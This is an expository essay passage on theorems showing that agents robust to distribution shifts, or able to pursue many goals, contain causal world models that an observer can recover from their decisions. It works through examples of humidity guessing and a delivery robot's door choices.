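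If the technician keeps the fan running, the best guess is "humid" in both buildings, so the agent's guess does not distinguish the buildings. Richens and Everitt therefore use mixtures of interventions, in which each intervention occurs with a fixed probability. Suppose the technician keeps the fan running each day with probability q, and otherwise uses a dehumidifier to keep the lab dry. The agent knows q but not what the technician did that day.

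The lab is now humid with probability 0.8q in the first building and 0.6q in the second. An optimal agent guesses "humid" when this probability is above one half, so it changes its guess at q = 0.625 in the first building and at about 0.833 in the second. An observer who varies q and sees only the guesses can tell which building the agent is adapted to.

The switching point q* also gives the exact probability, P(Y=1 | do(X=1)) = 1/(2q*). If the best guess under do(X=1) is "dry", the observer mixes that intervention with a humidifier instead of a dehumidifier. The general proof uses the same method. The difference between the expected payoffs of two decisions changes linearly as the mixture moves from one intervention to the other, and the point where it reaches zero determines the size of the difference under the intervention of interest.

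In the first building, the observer can find in this way that the lab is humid with probability 0.8 if the technician keeps the fan running, 0.4 if the technician keeps it off, and 0.6 if nobody touches it. The probability x that the fan is running when nobody touches it then follows from 0.8x + 0.4(1 − x) = 0.6, which gives x = 0.5. The general proof also works backwards from the payoff, starting with the variables that affect it directly, then their causes, and so on until everything upstream is covered. The test for whether one variable directly causes another is whether changing the first affects the second while all the others are held fixed.

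In the second building, the same procedure shows only that the fan has no effect on the humidity. The fan does not affect the payoff there, so we cannot learn from the guesses what switches it on. To conclude that humidity affects the fan, we must also use the correlation in the records and assume that nothing else causes both.

If the agent can see the fan, we can work out the rest from its guesses. Suppose the technician makes the lab humid with probability r and dry otherwise. In the second building, an optimal agent changes its guess at r = 3/11 if it sees the fan running, and at r = 9/13 if it sees the fan off. The only values consistent with both thresholds are P(X=1 | Y=1) = 2/3 and P(X=1 | Y=0) = 1/4.

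### The three theorems

Richens and Everitt consider local interventions, which change a variable's value by a fixed rule that doesn't depend on any other variable. Such a rule can set the variable to a constant, add a fixed amount or swap 0 and 1. A non-local rule that made the humidity depend on the fan would create a loop if the humidity already affected the fan, so anyone using it would have to know the graph in advance. They also count hiding some of the agent's observations as a local intervention.

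They make two main assumptions. The agent's decision does not affect any environment variable that matters for its utility, and no single policy is optimal under every probability distribution of the environment. For almost all decision tasks that meet these conditions, they prove the following:

- **Theorem 1.** Given the agent's optimal policies under all mixtures of local interventions, one can compute the causal graph and the joint probabilities of all variables upstream of the utility.
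- **Theorem 2.** If the agent's expected utility is within δ of the optimum under every such mixture, one can compute an approximate causal model. For small δ, the errors in its probabilities grow at most linearly with δ.
- **Theorem 3.** Conversely, given a causal model, one can compute optimal policies for all these shifts. If its probabilities contain small errors, the regret grows linearly with them.

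The regret in Theorem 2 is absolute and worst-case, because the bound δ applies to every shift.

Theorem 3 also holds for any other utility that depends on the same variables. In principle, someone could extract the causal model from an agent that only guesses the humidity and use that model to decide when to store paper in the lab.

The theorems imply that an agent trained only on the records of fan and humidity cannot reliably adapt in both buildings, because the records are the same but the right responses differ. It also needs data from changed conditions, experiments of its own, or prior assumptions that happen to suit the building. Richens and Everitt conclude that many problems of transferring a trained system to new conditions involve hidden causal discovery.

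They describe their result as a "more precise, causal good regulator theorem". It avoids the main weakness of Conant and Ashby's theorem, under which even a switch stuck in one position counts as a model. A constant response cannot be optimal here, since the shifts change which decision is best. However, the first assumption excludes regulators. No agent the theorem covers controls anything, including the one that guesses the humidity. For the same reason, the causal model contains no transition probabilities that depend on the agent's actions, although the paper's title calls it a world model.

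Richens and Everitt also write that a robust agent "must have learned" a causal model. Their proof shows that the model can be recovered from the agent's policy, but not how the agent acquired that policy, which a designer might have written, or whether the agent uses the model to choose its actions.

### Agents that make mistakes

In the humidity example, an agent with regret of at most δ can guess wrongly whenever the expected payoffs of the two guesses differ by no more than δ. Its switching point can lie anywhere between (1 − δ) and (1 + δ) times the optimal one. With δ = 0.1, the agent switches somewhere between 0.56 and 0.69 in the first building and between 0.75 and 0.92 in the second. The ranges don't overlap, so the observer can still tell the buildings apart. In the first building, the true value of P(Y=1 | do(X=1)) is 0.8, but the observer's estimate can be anywhere from 0.73 to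 0.89.

The two ranges meet at δ = 1/7. For larger δ, this switching point is no longer a reliable guide, but a simpler test still works. If the technician keeps the fan off, the lab is humid with probability 0.4 in the first building and 0.6 in the second. The best guess is therefore "not humid" in the first building and "humid" in the second, and an agent with a regret below 0.2 has to make those guesses.

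An observer may miss arrows whose effects are small compared with the agent's regret. Richens and Everitt's method leaves out any arrow if the agent's mistakes could explain the evidence for it, so the resulting graph can be incomplete but has no false arrows.

They tested a simple version of the method on 1,000 randomly generated environments. In each, one hidden binary variable caused another, and an agent chose between two decisions. The agent chose at random whenever the worse decision was within the regret bound. When the bound was 30 per cent of the difference in expected utility between the two decisions before the shift, the method still found the correct causal direction in about 90 per cent of the environments, compared with 50 per cent for random guessing.

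Richens and Everitt calculated the simulated agent's decisions from the true causal model. The simulation therefore shows that an observer can extract the model from imperfect decisions, but it provides no evidence about whether trained agents are robust enough for this to work.

### How much depends on the assumptions

The agent receives a description of the shift. In the example, it has to know q, although it cannot observe the technician. Richens and Everitt argue that this makes the agent's task easier and their result stronger. An agent that does well without the description could also do well with it by ignoring it, so any knowledge that the easier task requires, the harder task requires too.

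That argument is valid, but the harder task may be impossible. An agent that does not know q and sees nothing must follow the same policy for every q. The best guess is "dry" at q = 0 and "humid" at q = 1, so no single policy is optimal for every q, however much the agent knows about fans. In such cases the theorem does not apply to agents without a description, because none of them meets its standard.

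Some agents can infer the shift from experience. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* considers agents that receive only their own history. Suppose a delivery robot works in one of two buildings, and a certain errand requires it to leave the same room by a different door in each building. If every good policy passes through that room, and the robot does well enough in both buildings, its memory when it reaches the room must tend to differ between the two buildings. But this memory could be a single bit recording which building it is in.

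To recover transition probabilities from the memory, the paper also assumes that the memory is sufficient to predict the values of many auxiliary goals. Each of these values amounts to the expected value of some function of the next state, so the paper comes close to assuming that the memory already contains the transition probabilities.

The assumption that no single policy is always optimal excludes agents that can see everything relevant to their decision. If the agent could read a humidity display in the lab, guessing whatever it showed would be optimal under every shift, and the agent would not need to know anything about fans or dehumidifiers. The theorem therefore may not apply to a robot that keeps consulting its sensors, as Brooks recommended, if those sensors show everything relevant to its decision.

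The observer must also know the agent's utility. Suppose a correct guess of "humid" earns 5/3 and a correct guess of "dry" still earns 1. An optimal agent in the second building would switch at q = 0.625, just as the original agent did in the first building. An observer who did not know about the higher payoff would conclude that the fan causes humidity.

In this case, the observer could find the payoffs by asking about a different mixture. If the technician makes the lab humid with probability r and dry otherwise, the fan is irrelevant and the switching point depends only on the payoffs. The switching point is 1/2 if the payoffs are equal and 3/8 if "humid" earns 5/3. So the assumption of a known utility is less important than it looks, at least in simple tasks.

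The observer must also choose the variables and include every common cause. The agent need not observe all of these variables, but it must cope with shifts in all of them.

Finally, the theorems hold for "almost all" tasks, meaning that the exceptions would have probability zero if one drew the probabilities and payoffs at random from a smooth distribution. As an example of an exception, Richens and Everitt give a variable that affects the spread of the utility but not its average.

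Such exceptions may not be rare in practice, because people do not choose payoffs at random. Suppose the agent also earns a bonus whenever the building's lift works, whatever it guesses about the humidity. The lift affects the agent's utility, but the best guess never depends on it. The agent can therefore be optimal under every shift without knowing how often the lift works or what makes it fail. If payoffs were chosen at random, the value of the bonus would almost certainly depend on the guess, but an employer who pays for two unrelated things would probably keep them separate.

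The interventions used in the proof can reveal effects even when they cancel out. For example, the fan might draw in damp air but also switch on a heater that dries the lab, so that the two effects cancel exactly. An intervention that changes the fan while holding the heater fixed can separate them.

### Decisions that affect the environment

Richens and Everitt expected their results to extend to agents whose decisions change the environment. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) prove such an extension in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*. Mediation means the agent's actions affect its utility through the environment, as when a factory robot moves materials and uses tools. They describe the algorithm and its assumptions in an earlier paper, *Causal Discovery via Adaptive Agents in Multi-Agent and Sequential Decision Tasks* (2025).

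In the paper's worked example, a decision D affects a variable B, which may in turn affect A, and the agent earns 1 if D matches A. All three are binary. The observer first considers an intervention that sets B to 0, after which A is 0 with probability 0.7. If this intervention is applied with probability q, and one that sets A to 1 is applied otherwise, an optimal agent switches its decision at q = 5/7, and the observer can recover 0.7 from that value. Setting B also stops D from affecting B, so the calculation is the same as for an agent that only guesses A.

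The algorithm assumes that the observer already knows which variables the decision directly affects, what else affects those variables, and with what probabilities. It therefore does not recover how D affects B. In another example, an agent controls a sprinkler. The month affects the chance of rain, and both rain and the sprinkler can make the grass wet. The algorithm can recover how rain depends on the month, but it takes as given how the sprinkler and the rain affect the grass.

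A simpler garden without rain shows why some such assumption is necessary. Suppose the agent gains 1 if the grass is wet and loses 0.3 if it runs the sprinkler. In one garden, the grass is wet with probability 0.9 if the sprinkler runs and 0.4 if it does not. In another, the probabilities are 0.7 and 0.2. The agent should run the sprinkler whenever this raises the probability of wet grass by more than 0.3. The increase is 0.5 in both gardens, and any mixture of local interventions on the grass multiplies it by the same factor in both. The optimal decisions are the same under every shift, so no observer can tell the gardens apart from them. With other payoffs, the decisions would depend on a different combination of the two probabilities, but they would still determine only that combination.

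An agent can therefore adapt perfectly to all these shifts even though the direct effects of its actions cannot be fully inferred from its policy. This is a serious gap for anyone interested in world models. For the delivery robot, these direct effects include how often a door opens when the robot tries it.

Ceriscioli and Mohan partly close the gap for tasks with many steps. They treat the agent's previous action as an ordinary variable and examine its current decision. Suppose the sprinkler agent cannot see the grass, and today it earns 1 for watering dry grass or for leaving wet grass alone. Its best decision depends on how likely yesterday's watering is to have left the grass wet. An observer can ask about days after the sprinkler ran and days after it did not, recover the probability of wet grass in each case, and calculate the transition probabilities from such results.

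In return, the agent must respond optimally to interventions on hidden parts of the environment and on its own past actions. The algorithm also uses the reward from a single step, but an agent with a longer task may give up some reward now to get more later. If the probabilities change over time, as when irrigation matters only in the dry season, the observer must repeat the procedure for different periods.

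The algorithm in the earlier paper requires exactly optimal policies. Ceriscioli and Mohan wrote that they were working on a version for agents with bounded regret. They also show that when several agents share an environment, one robust agent can be enough to recover the causal model. The observer treats the other agents' decisions as ordinary variables with fixed policies, recovers the model from the robust agent, and can then calculate optimal policies for the others.

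Ceriscioli and Mohan (2026), in *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs*, study agents that have a causal model but do not know which shift has occurred. They prove that a standard family of planning methods still works when such an agent keeps joint beliefs about the present state and the shift, and updates them with each observation. The agent may never identify the shift, since different shifts can have the same result. For example, a technician could make a fair coin show heads three times in four by turning over half of the tails, or all of the tails and half of the heads. The planning result supports the view that causal models are useful, but it does not show that they are necessary.

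### Does robustness to every shift assume the conclusion?

To choose well when the technician keeps the fan running, an agent needs some information about what the fan does. The theorems require the agent to decide well under every local intervention on every variable, and under every mixture of these interventions. One can object that such an agent has causal knowledge almost by definition, so the theorems nearly assume their conclusion.

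Richens and Everitt have a good answer to the charge that the result is trivial. The agent in the example only guesses "humid" or "dry". It never reports a probability or makes a guess about the fan. Yet its guesses are enough to work out the probabilities of all variables upstream of the payoff, including the relationships between variables that the agent cannot see. The switching points show that good decisions require a complete causal model or something close to it, which is much more than one might have expected.

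Richens and Everitt also reply to a different charge of circularity. Earlier work on transportability established what causal knowledge one needs to apply results under new conditions when all of one's assumptions take the form of a causal graph. Deep learning systems can exploit many other regularities, so concluding from that work that they need causal models would be circular. Richens and Everitt place no restriction on how the agent arrives at its policy.

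These replies defend the proof, but they do not make the assumption easier to satisfy. Richens and Everitt list the large set of shifts as a limitation. With n binary variables, the proof covers each variable under every combination of the others' values, which makes n · 2ⁿ⁻¹ cases. For 20 variables, there are more than ten million cases, and each requires its own series of mixtures. The running time of Ceriscioli and Mohan's algorithm also grows exponentially with the number of variables.

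Richens and Everitt use the example of a doctor who moves to a new ward and knows that the patients there have received a certain treatment. To make good decisions at once, without experimenting on the patients, the doctor must know how the treatment affects their diseases and symptoms. This is plausible for the treatments that a doctor can handle. But no doctor copes with every possible intervention on every variable in the human body, so the theorem does not imply that any doctor has a complete causal model.

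Richens and Everitt expect agents that are robust to fewer shifts to have some causal knowledge, though less than the full model. The example of the two buildings supports this. An agent that adapts only to humidifiers and dehumidifiers can follow the same policy in both buildings without knowing that the fan exists. If it must also adapt when the technician keeps the fan off, it has to guess "dry" in the first building and "humid" in the second. This one additional shift makes the required response depend on the causal direction, but the agent still does not need to know how often the fan runs. Richens and Everitt leave to future work the general question of what agents must know to handle smaller sets of shifts.

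## Must an agent that can pursue many goals know how its environment works?

Richens and Everitt's agent has a single task and must cope with many changes to its environment. The delivery robot, by contrast, has varied errands, but its three doors behave the same way every day. For agents like the robot, Richens and colleagues proved that an observer can compute approximate transition probabilities from the policy alone, and that the approximation improves as the agent handles longer errands. They presented the theorem at a machine learning conference in 2025 as *General agents need world models* and later changed "need" to "contain" in the title. The new title is more accurate because the theorem concerns information that the policy contains.

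Richens and colleagues compare their result with planning, where a policy is worked out from a model and a goal, and inverse reinforcement learning, where the goal is worked out from a model and a policy. Their theorem covers the remaining case, in which an observer works out the model from the goals and the policy.

### Goals, depth and failure rate

A goal-conditioned policy depends on the current goal, so the robot may leave the office by different doors on different errands. The simplest goals specify a set of states or actions and a time, which can be now, the next step or eventually. Richens and colleagues combine these into sequences, such as "eventually reach the store, then eventually reach the lab". They also allow alternatives, so a maintenance robot might have to either carry out a series of repairs or find an engineer. A goal's depth is the number of sub-goals in its sequence,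 or in its longest sequence if there are alternatives.

An agent has a failure rate of at most δ up to depth n if, for every goal of depth n or less,

P(success) ≥ (1 − δ) × (the highest achievable probability of success).

This is a bound on relative, worst-case regret. If the best policy completes an errand with probability 0.76, an agent with δ = 0.1 must complete it with probability at least 0.684.

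### Reading a probability from the first move

Suppose the door between the office and the lab has become stiffer and now opens with probability 0.35. An observer who does not know this number gives the robot the goal of trying the lab door from the office 20 times and finishing with either at most k successes or more than k. The robot must commit to one of these results with its first move. If it first tries the lab door, only "at most k" counts, and if it first tries the store door, only "more than k" counts. This first move only signals the choice and is not one of the 20 tries.

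After that, the robot cannot influence the result. It has to return to the office after each success, but it has no time limit, so it can keep trying doors until it gets back. The number of successes follows a binomial distribution, and the robot does best by committing to the more probable result.

| k | Probability of at most k successes | Probability of more than k | Best commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
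| 5 | 0.25 | 0.75 | More than k |
| 6 | 0.42 | 0.58 | More than k |
| 7 | 0.60 | 0.40 | At most k |
| 8 | 0.76 | 0.24 | At most k |

An optimal robot therefore switches between k = 6 and k = 7. It would switch there for any probability between about 0.33 and 0.38, so the observer knows the door's probability to within about 0.03. The observer needs to see only the robot's first moves, not 20 tries at the door. Repeating the procedure for every combination of state, action and next state gives the whole table of transition probabilities.

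A robot that makes mistakes may commit to the less probable result only if that result is at least 1 − δ times as probable as the other. With δ = 0.1, the robot still has to switch between 6 and 7. With δ = 0.5, it can first choose "at most k" at k = 6, 7 or 8, so the observer's estimate, k/20, is 0.30, 0.35 or 0.40.

The agent must keep its failure rate within δ for every k, so even a very lenient δ, such as one half, rules out some choices. Committing to "more than 12" would succeed less than 1 per cent of the time, while "at most 12" would succeed more than 99 per cent of the time, so the agent must choose "at most 12". For each transition, the proof needs this guarantee only for the goals in the series, one for each k, not for all goals of the same depth.

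### How accurate the recovered model is

With t tries, the number of successes has mean tP and standard deviation √(tP(1 − P)), where P is the true probability. A standard inequality due to Chebyshev limits how often a random quantity falls far from its mean. It implies that the switching point is within 1/√(1 − δ) standard deviations of the mean. Dividing by t gives the error of the estimate. A goal with t tries has depth n = 2t + 1, because each try consists of two sub-goals (trying the door from the right room, and the outcome) and the first move adds one more. In terms of depth, the error therefore satisfies

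|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

| P | δ | Goal depth n | Bound on the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 101 | 0.068 |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 10,001 | 0.0068 |
| 0.3 | 0.99 | 10,001 | 0.065 |
| 0.001 | 0.1 | 101 | 0.0047 |

Goals that are a hundred times as deep make the model ten times as accurate. Deeper goals can also compensate for poor performance. An agent that succeeds one hundredth as often as the best policy on goals of depth 10,001 reveals about as much as one that succeeds nine tenths as often on goals of depth 101.

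In the last row, the possible error is nearly five times the probability itself. An optimal robot with 50 tries commits to "no successes" whenever the door opens with a probability below about 0.014, so it makes the same choices whether the door opens once in a hundred tries, once in a thousand or never. Richens and colleagues conclude that an agent with limited goals need not learn about rare transitions. This gap is significant if a rare transition has serious consequences, such as flooding the lab. If the door never opens, the bound is zero, because any robot with δ below 1 has to avoid committing to an impossible result.

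For small δ and deep goals, Richens and colleagues also derive a sharper bound, under which the error shrinks like δ/√n plus 1/n. The general bound is much too loose for nearly optimal agents. An optimal agent switches at the median number of successes, which is within one of the mean, so after 5,000 tries the error is at most 0.0002. The general bound gives 0.0065 because it relies on Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for distributions of any shape.

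With many tries, the binomial distribution is close to a bell curve. A failure rate of 0.1 then allows the switching point to move by only about 0.07 standard deviations, while the general bound allows 1.05. For P = 0.3 and δ = 0.1, the bell-curve estimate is about 0.001 at a depth of 10,001, compared with 0.0068 for the general bound. At a depth of 101, the two are nearly the same. The bell-curve estimate also requires tP(1 − P) to be large, so it does not help with rare transitions.

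### Can a failure rate stay fixed as goals get deeper?

Richens and colleagues point out that for any fixed δ below 1, deep enough goals make the model as accurate as one likes. But few agents can keep δ fixed as goals get deeper. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove in *World Models in Pieces* that for any δ below 1, a deterministic, memoryless agent that is not optimal does worse than δ allows on some goal, though that goal may be very deep. For example, an agent that does 99 per cent as well as possible on one task does only 37 per cent as well as possible when it has to complete a hundred such tasks in a row.

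Lu and colleagues therefore examine one transition at a time and require competence only on goals that depend on that transition. In each goal, the agent chooses between achieving exactly r successes and exactly r + 1. For P = 0.3 and δ = 0.1, their error bound with 50 tries is 0.039, which is better than Richens and colleagues' 0.068. With 5,000 tries it is 0.026, which is worse than Richens and colleagues' 0.0068. The part of Lu and colleagues' bound that comes from δ does not shrink with more tries. As tries increase, neighbouring numbers of successes become almost equally probable, so an agent with nonzero tolerance δ can misjudge the most likely number by a wide margin.

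Their procedure also takes the true probability as an input. It can certify that an agent knows a particular transition, but an observer who does not know the environment would need something like the method of Richens and colleagues.

### What the theorem assumes

The environment must have finitely many states, at least two actions, and transition probabilities that never change, and the agent must be able to reach any state from any other. The agent observes the state completely and follows a deterministic policy.

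The proof depends on these conditions because the agent must repeat the same transition many times. If the doors wore out, the 20 tries would not all have the same probability of success. If a failed try could send the robot down a stairwell with no way back, it might not finish the series. The theorem therefore does not cover environments with irreversible accidents, although a robot's knowledge of such accidents might matter more than anything else it knows.

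A deterministic robot also gives the observer the same answer every time. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to agents that randomise or see only part of the state.

Finally, the agent must accept the goals used in the proof as inputs, including ones that few people would give a robot, such as getting through a door at most six times out of 20. Richens and colleagues expect that other sets of simple tasks would also work, and their experiment used a different set from the one in the proof.

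### Agents that pursue only immediate outcomes

At a depth of 1, the error bound gives no information. In a second theorem, Richens and colleagues prove that an agent can be optimal for all goals it must achieve at the very next step without having a world model. For these goals, at least, the uninformative bound is therefore not a weakness of their method.

Suppose the robot is in the office and can try either the store door, which opens with probability 0.9, or the lab door, which opens with probability 0.35. To reach a given room at the next step, it tries the door to that room. To stay in the office, it tries the lab door, because that door sticks more often. An observer can infer from these choices that the store door is more reliable. But the robot would make the same choices if the probabilities were 0.02 and 0.01, so either probability could be almost anything.

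In general, an agent with immediate goals needs to know only which action is best in each state for each set of desired next states. In their proof, Richens and colleagues consider environments in which all actions have the same effects. Every choice is then optimal whatever the transition probabilities are, so the agent's choices can't be used to put bounds on any of them.

The result does not depend on exact ties, which may be unrealistic. We can start from any environment, shrink the differences between its actions' probabilities to a tiny fraction of their size, and add them to almost any set of probabilities that is the same for every action. The best actions stay the same, while the probabilities can be nearly anything.

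Several tries matter because the robot must then consider how likely the lab door is to open. If the robot must commit to success or failure beforehand, even a single try can reveal whether the door opens more than half the time. Each additional try lets the observer compare the probability with a finer set of thresholds.

### An experiment with agents that sometimes fail completely

Richens and colleagues tested the extraction in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, in which each action had at most 5 possible outcomes. The agents learned from between 500 and 10,000 steps of random behaviour. For each amount of experience, Richens and colleagues trained ten agents on different data and questioned them about goals with depths from 10 to 600. The average errors in the recovered probabilities were as follows:

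| Steps of experience | Depth 10 | Depth 50 | Depth 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.077 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.031 |

At every goal depth, and however much experience they had, the agents failed some goals completely (a relative failure rate of 1). The theorem guarantees nothing about such agents, but the extraction still worked fairly well. Its average error fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n, as the worst-case bound does, where n is the greatest goal depth the agents could handle with an average failure rate of 4 per cent.

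An agent can fail badly on some goals and still reveal a lot about its environment, partly because of the kind of goal used in the experiment. The observer asks the agent to choose between a long run of failures and a shorter run of successes, and varies the length of the shorter run. For the lab door, an optimal robot prefers 20 successes in a row to 50 failures in a row, but prefers the 50 failures to 21 successes. A robot that believes the door opens with probability 0.33 instead of 0.35 already prefers the failures to 19 successes. The 19 successes are in fact about five times as probable as the 50 failures, so the robot's relative failure rate on this goal is 80 per cent. Yet the observer's estimate of 0.33 is off by only 0.02. If the runs were six times as long, the same error in the robot's belief would cause a failure rate of almost 100 per cent on some goals.

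The agents in this experiment were model-based, meaning that each learned a table of transition probabilities from its experience and used it to plan. The extraction procedure had access only to the agents' choices. The experiment therefore shows that an observer can recover a model from the behaviour of an imperfect agent that has one. It does not test whether agents that were not built to learn a model also contain one.

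In the table, the error for agents with 10,000 steps of experience hardly falls beyond a depth of 50. These agents had tried each action in each state about 100 times on average, and an estimate of a probability of 0.2 from 100 tries is typically off by about 0.03. The remaining error at large depths therefore seems to come from the agent's own model, which the observer was probably recovering almost exactly.

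Richens and colleagues also replace the theorem's assumption that the agent does well in the real environment with the assumption that it does well by the standards of its own model. The same procedure then returns that model, whether or not it is accurate. This version assumes that the agent has a model, so it cannot show that competence requires one, but it could help an observer find out what an agent believes.

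### New goals and new environments

An agent can pursue every goal optimally and still lack some of the causal knowledge that Richens and Everitt's agent must have. In the earlier example, two buildings have identical records, but the fan affects the humidity in one and the humidity affects the fan in the other. If the fan and the humidity together make up the environment's state, and the transition probabilities are also the same in both buildings, an agent that plans from these probabilities will choose the best actions for any goal in either building. It does not need to know which variable causes the other within a single time step.

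That ignorance becomes a problem if a technician keeps the fan running, because the effect on the humidity then depends on the building. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than adapting to new goals. They add that transition probabilities contain some causal information, since they specify what happens when the agent itself acts. If the agent could switch the fan on and off, its transition probabilities would include the effect of doing so.

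The word "strictly" is correct for this example but not in general. The agent in the garden with the sprinkler could adapt to every local intervention on the grass without revealing the probability that the grass was wet with watering or the probability that it was wet without watering. An agent that could pursue many goals in that garden would reveal both. So when an agent's actions affect its environment, adapting to changes and pursuing many goals can each require causal knowledge that the other does not.

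### How many bits does good control require?

Most controllers have one goal, not thousands. Their behaviour cannot reveal a complete world model, but one can still ask how much information it requires or reveals. In 2000, Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, compared controllers that observe a system before acting on it with controllers that act blindly. They measured success, as Conant and Ashby did, by entropy, and proved that

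ΔH_closed ≤ ΔH_open + I.

Here ΔH_closed is the reduction in entropy that an observing controller achieves, ΔH_open is the most that a blind controller can achieve, and I is the information, in bits, that the observation gives about the system's state. Each bit of information therefore allows at most one extra bit of entropy reduction.

Their example works exactly like the staircase lamp. If people leave the bottom switch in each position half the time, a blind regulator at the top cannot reduce the lamp's one bit of entropy. A regulator that sees the bottom switch gains one bit of information and reduces the entropy to zero. If its sensor is wrong one time in ten, it gains 0.53 bits and can reduce the entropy by that amount. If the wire to the bottom switch is broken, a blind regulator can keep the lamp steady, so good control requires no information.

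Touchette and Lloyd point out in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems* that a controller that has made its observation is in the same position as a blind controller facing a less uncertain system. The observation removes I bits of uncertainty on average, and the action can remove at most ΔH_open more.

The theorem also applies to chaotic systems, in which small uncertainties grow. If every available action doubles the uncertainty at each step, a controller has to gather at least one bit of information per step just to keep the system within the same range. But this information is about the system's present state, not about how the system responds to actions.

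Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, count bits about the transition probabilities instead. They imagine an observer who considers all possible transition probabilities equally likely and then learns which policy is optimal for a known reward. The reward depends on the state and differs between at least two states. The policy is deterministic and memoryless, so it is just a list with one action for each state. With N states and M actions, the observer gains exactly

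N log₂ M bits.

For three rooms and two actions, that is 3 bits. There are eight policies, and the proof shows that each is optimal in an equal share of environments. Suppose two policies differ only in the office, where one takes action a and the other takes b. If we exchange the effects of a and b in the office, the second policy does as well in the new environment as the first did in the old one. Every environment in which the first policy is optimal therefore has a counterpart in which the second is. Ties between policies have probability zero, so learning the optimal policy rules out seven eighths of the possible environments. The result holds whether the agent maximises a total over a fixed period, a discounted total or a long-run average.

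Three bits is little information about an environment of this size, which has 12 independent transition probabilities. In an environment as large as the one in the experiment, with 20 states and 5 actions, an optimal policy would give about 46 bits of information about 1,900 probabilities. No policy of this kind could reveal more, because N log₂ M bits are also enough to write the policy down. The agents that Richens and colleagues study can reveal more because they have a different policy for each goal.

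The result even covers an agent that maximises only the reward at the next step, provided it might start in any state. This is compatible with the theorem about immediate outcomes because the observer learns only which action is better in each state. That rules out many combinations of probabilities, but each probability taken alone could still have almost any value.

The number of bits also depends on what the observer knew beforehand. Harwood and colleagues show that their result holds for any prior beliefs that treat all actions alike. But someone who already knows that the lab door is the only way into the lab learns nothing from seeing the robot use it.

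The policy "always take the first action" also gives 3 bits in the three-room example, because it is optimal in only one eighth of the possible environments. A machine stuck on the first action behaves the same way, and an observer who did not know that this behaviour was optimal would learn nothing about the environment from it. The information therefore comes from the policy together with the fact that it is optimal. Harwood and colleagues do not say what form a model inside the agent would take, or how many bits remain if the agent is only nearly optimal, chooses at random or sees only part of the state.

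## What survives when agents randomise, sometimes fail or cannot see everything?

The theorem of Richens and colleagues covers agents that never randomise, see the whole state and keep their failure rate below a fixed limit on every goal. Few agents meet all three conditions, because many trained agents randomise, most fail completely at something, and robots rarely see everything that matters. Several papers from 2026 relax these conditions, and each relaxation changes what an observer can recover.

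### Agents that randomise

Suppose the delivery robot has to try the lab door 20 times, and the door opens with probability 0.35. The robot's first move commits it to "at most k successes" or "more than k". If it randomises, it may commit to either, so the observer has to check which one it chooses more often. In *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, Santiago Cifuentes proves that the observer can still infer the door's probability from this preference, provided that the relative, worst-case failure rate δ is below 1/2.

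Suppose δ = 0.2, so the robot must succeed at least 80 per cent as often as the best policy. At k = 5, the better commitment succeeds with probability 0.75 and the worse one with probability 0.25. A robot that picks the worse one 30 per cent of the time succeeds with probability 0.60, which is just about enough. The same calculation for other values of k gives the following limits:

| k | Better commitment | How often the robot may pick the worse one |
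|---|---|---|
| 5 | More than k | 30 per cent |
| 6 | More than k | 70 per cent |
| 7 | At most k | 60 per cent |
| 8 | At most k | 29 per cent |

The robot therefore has to favour "more than k" up to k = 5 and "at most k" from k = 8, but it can favour either at 6 and 7. Cifuentes's estimate is the largest k at which the robot does not favour "at most k", divided by the number of tries. With 20 tries, that k can be 5, 6 or 7, so the estimate can be 0.25, 0.30 or 0.35.

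For n tries, the general bound is

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P)L / n) + 2L/(3n) + 1/n, where L = ln[2(1 − δ)/(1 − 2δ)].

This gives 0.23 for the example, more than twice the largest possible error, and 0.010 with 5,000 tries. The bound worsens slowly as δ approaches 1/2, and with 5,000 tries it is still only 0.025 at δ = 0.499.

The guarantee disappears at δ = 1/2. A robot that tosses a coin to choose its commitment succeeds half the time on each of these goals. Even a policy that always succeeded would do only twice as well, so the robot's relative failure rate is at most 1/2. Yet it chooses the same way for every door.

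No other set of goals would remove this limit, although Cifuentes attributes it to the either-or goals in the proof. Suppose a robot tosses a coin at the start of each errand. On heads it follows the best policy for a lab door that opens with probability 0.35, and on tails the best policy for one that opens with probability 0.7. Whichever door the building has, the robot succeeds at least half as often as the best policy on every goal, so nobody can tell from its behaviour which door it is. A deterministic robot cannot hedge like this, which is why Richens and colleagues could allow any failure rate below 1.

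### Goals with only two alternatives

The formal version of a goal such as "at most 6 successes in 20 tries" has to list every order of successes and failures that would count. The complete either-or goal contains over a million sequences. Cifuentes shows that two are enough. The agent chooses between a run of successes and a run of failures, as in the experiment by Richens and colleagues.

For the lab door, 8 successes in a row have a probability of about 0.00022, 20 failures in a row about 0.00018, and 9 successes in a row about 0.00008. So an optimal robot prefers 8 successes to 20 failures, but prefers 20 failures to 9 successes. It makes both choices only if the door opens with a probability between about 0.346 and 0.365. Counting successes in 20 tries, at the same goal depth, narrowed the probability only to between 0.33 and 0.38. In general, the error of the new estimate shrinks in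 proportion to log n / n, faster than the 1/√n of the original theorem.

But almost every attempt at such a goal fails. A run of 100 failures at this door has a probability of about 2 in 10¹⁹, so nobody could measure the agent's failure rate on it by counting successes. This makes it very hard to check the assumption that the agent is competent at these goals.

Cifuentes proves this result only for deterministic agents with δ below 1/2, but it probably extends to agents that randomise. With δ = 0.2, a randomising robot would still have to favour 7 successes over 20 failures, and 20 failures over 9 successes.

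### Failing on average

Nayebi limits the average relative regret over all the goals in the test rather than the worst-case failure rate, so the agent may fail some goals completely.

The proof treats each commitment as a bet. Suppose the better bet wins with probability ½ + m and the worse one with probability ½ − m, and the agent picks the worse one with probability w. Each wrong choice loses 2m out of a possible ½ + m, so the relative regret is

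δ = w · 4m / (1 + 2m).

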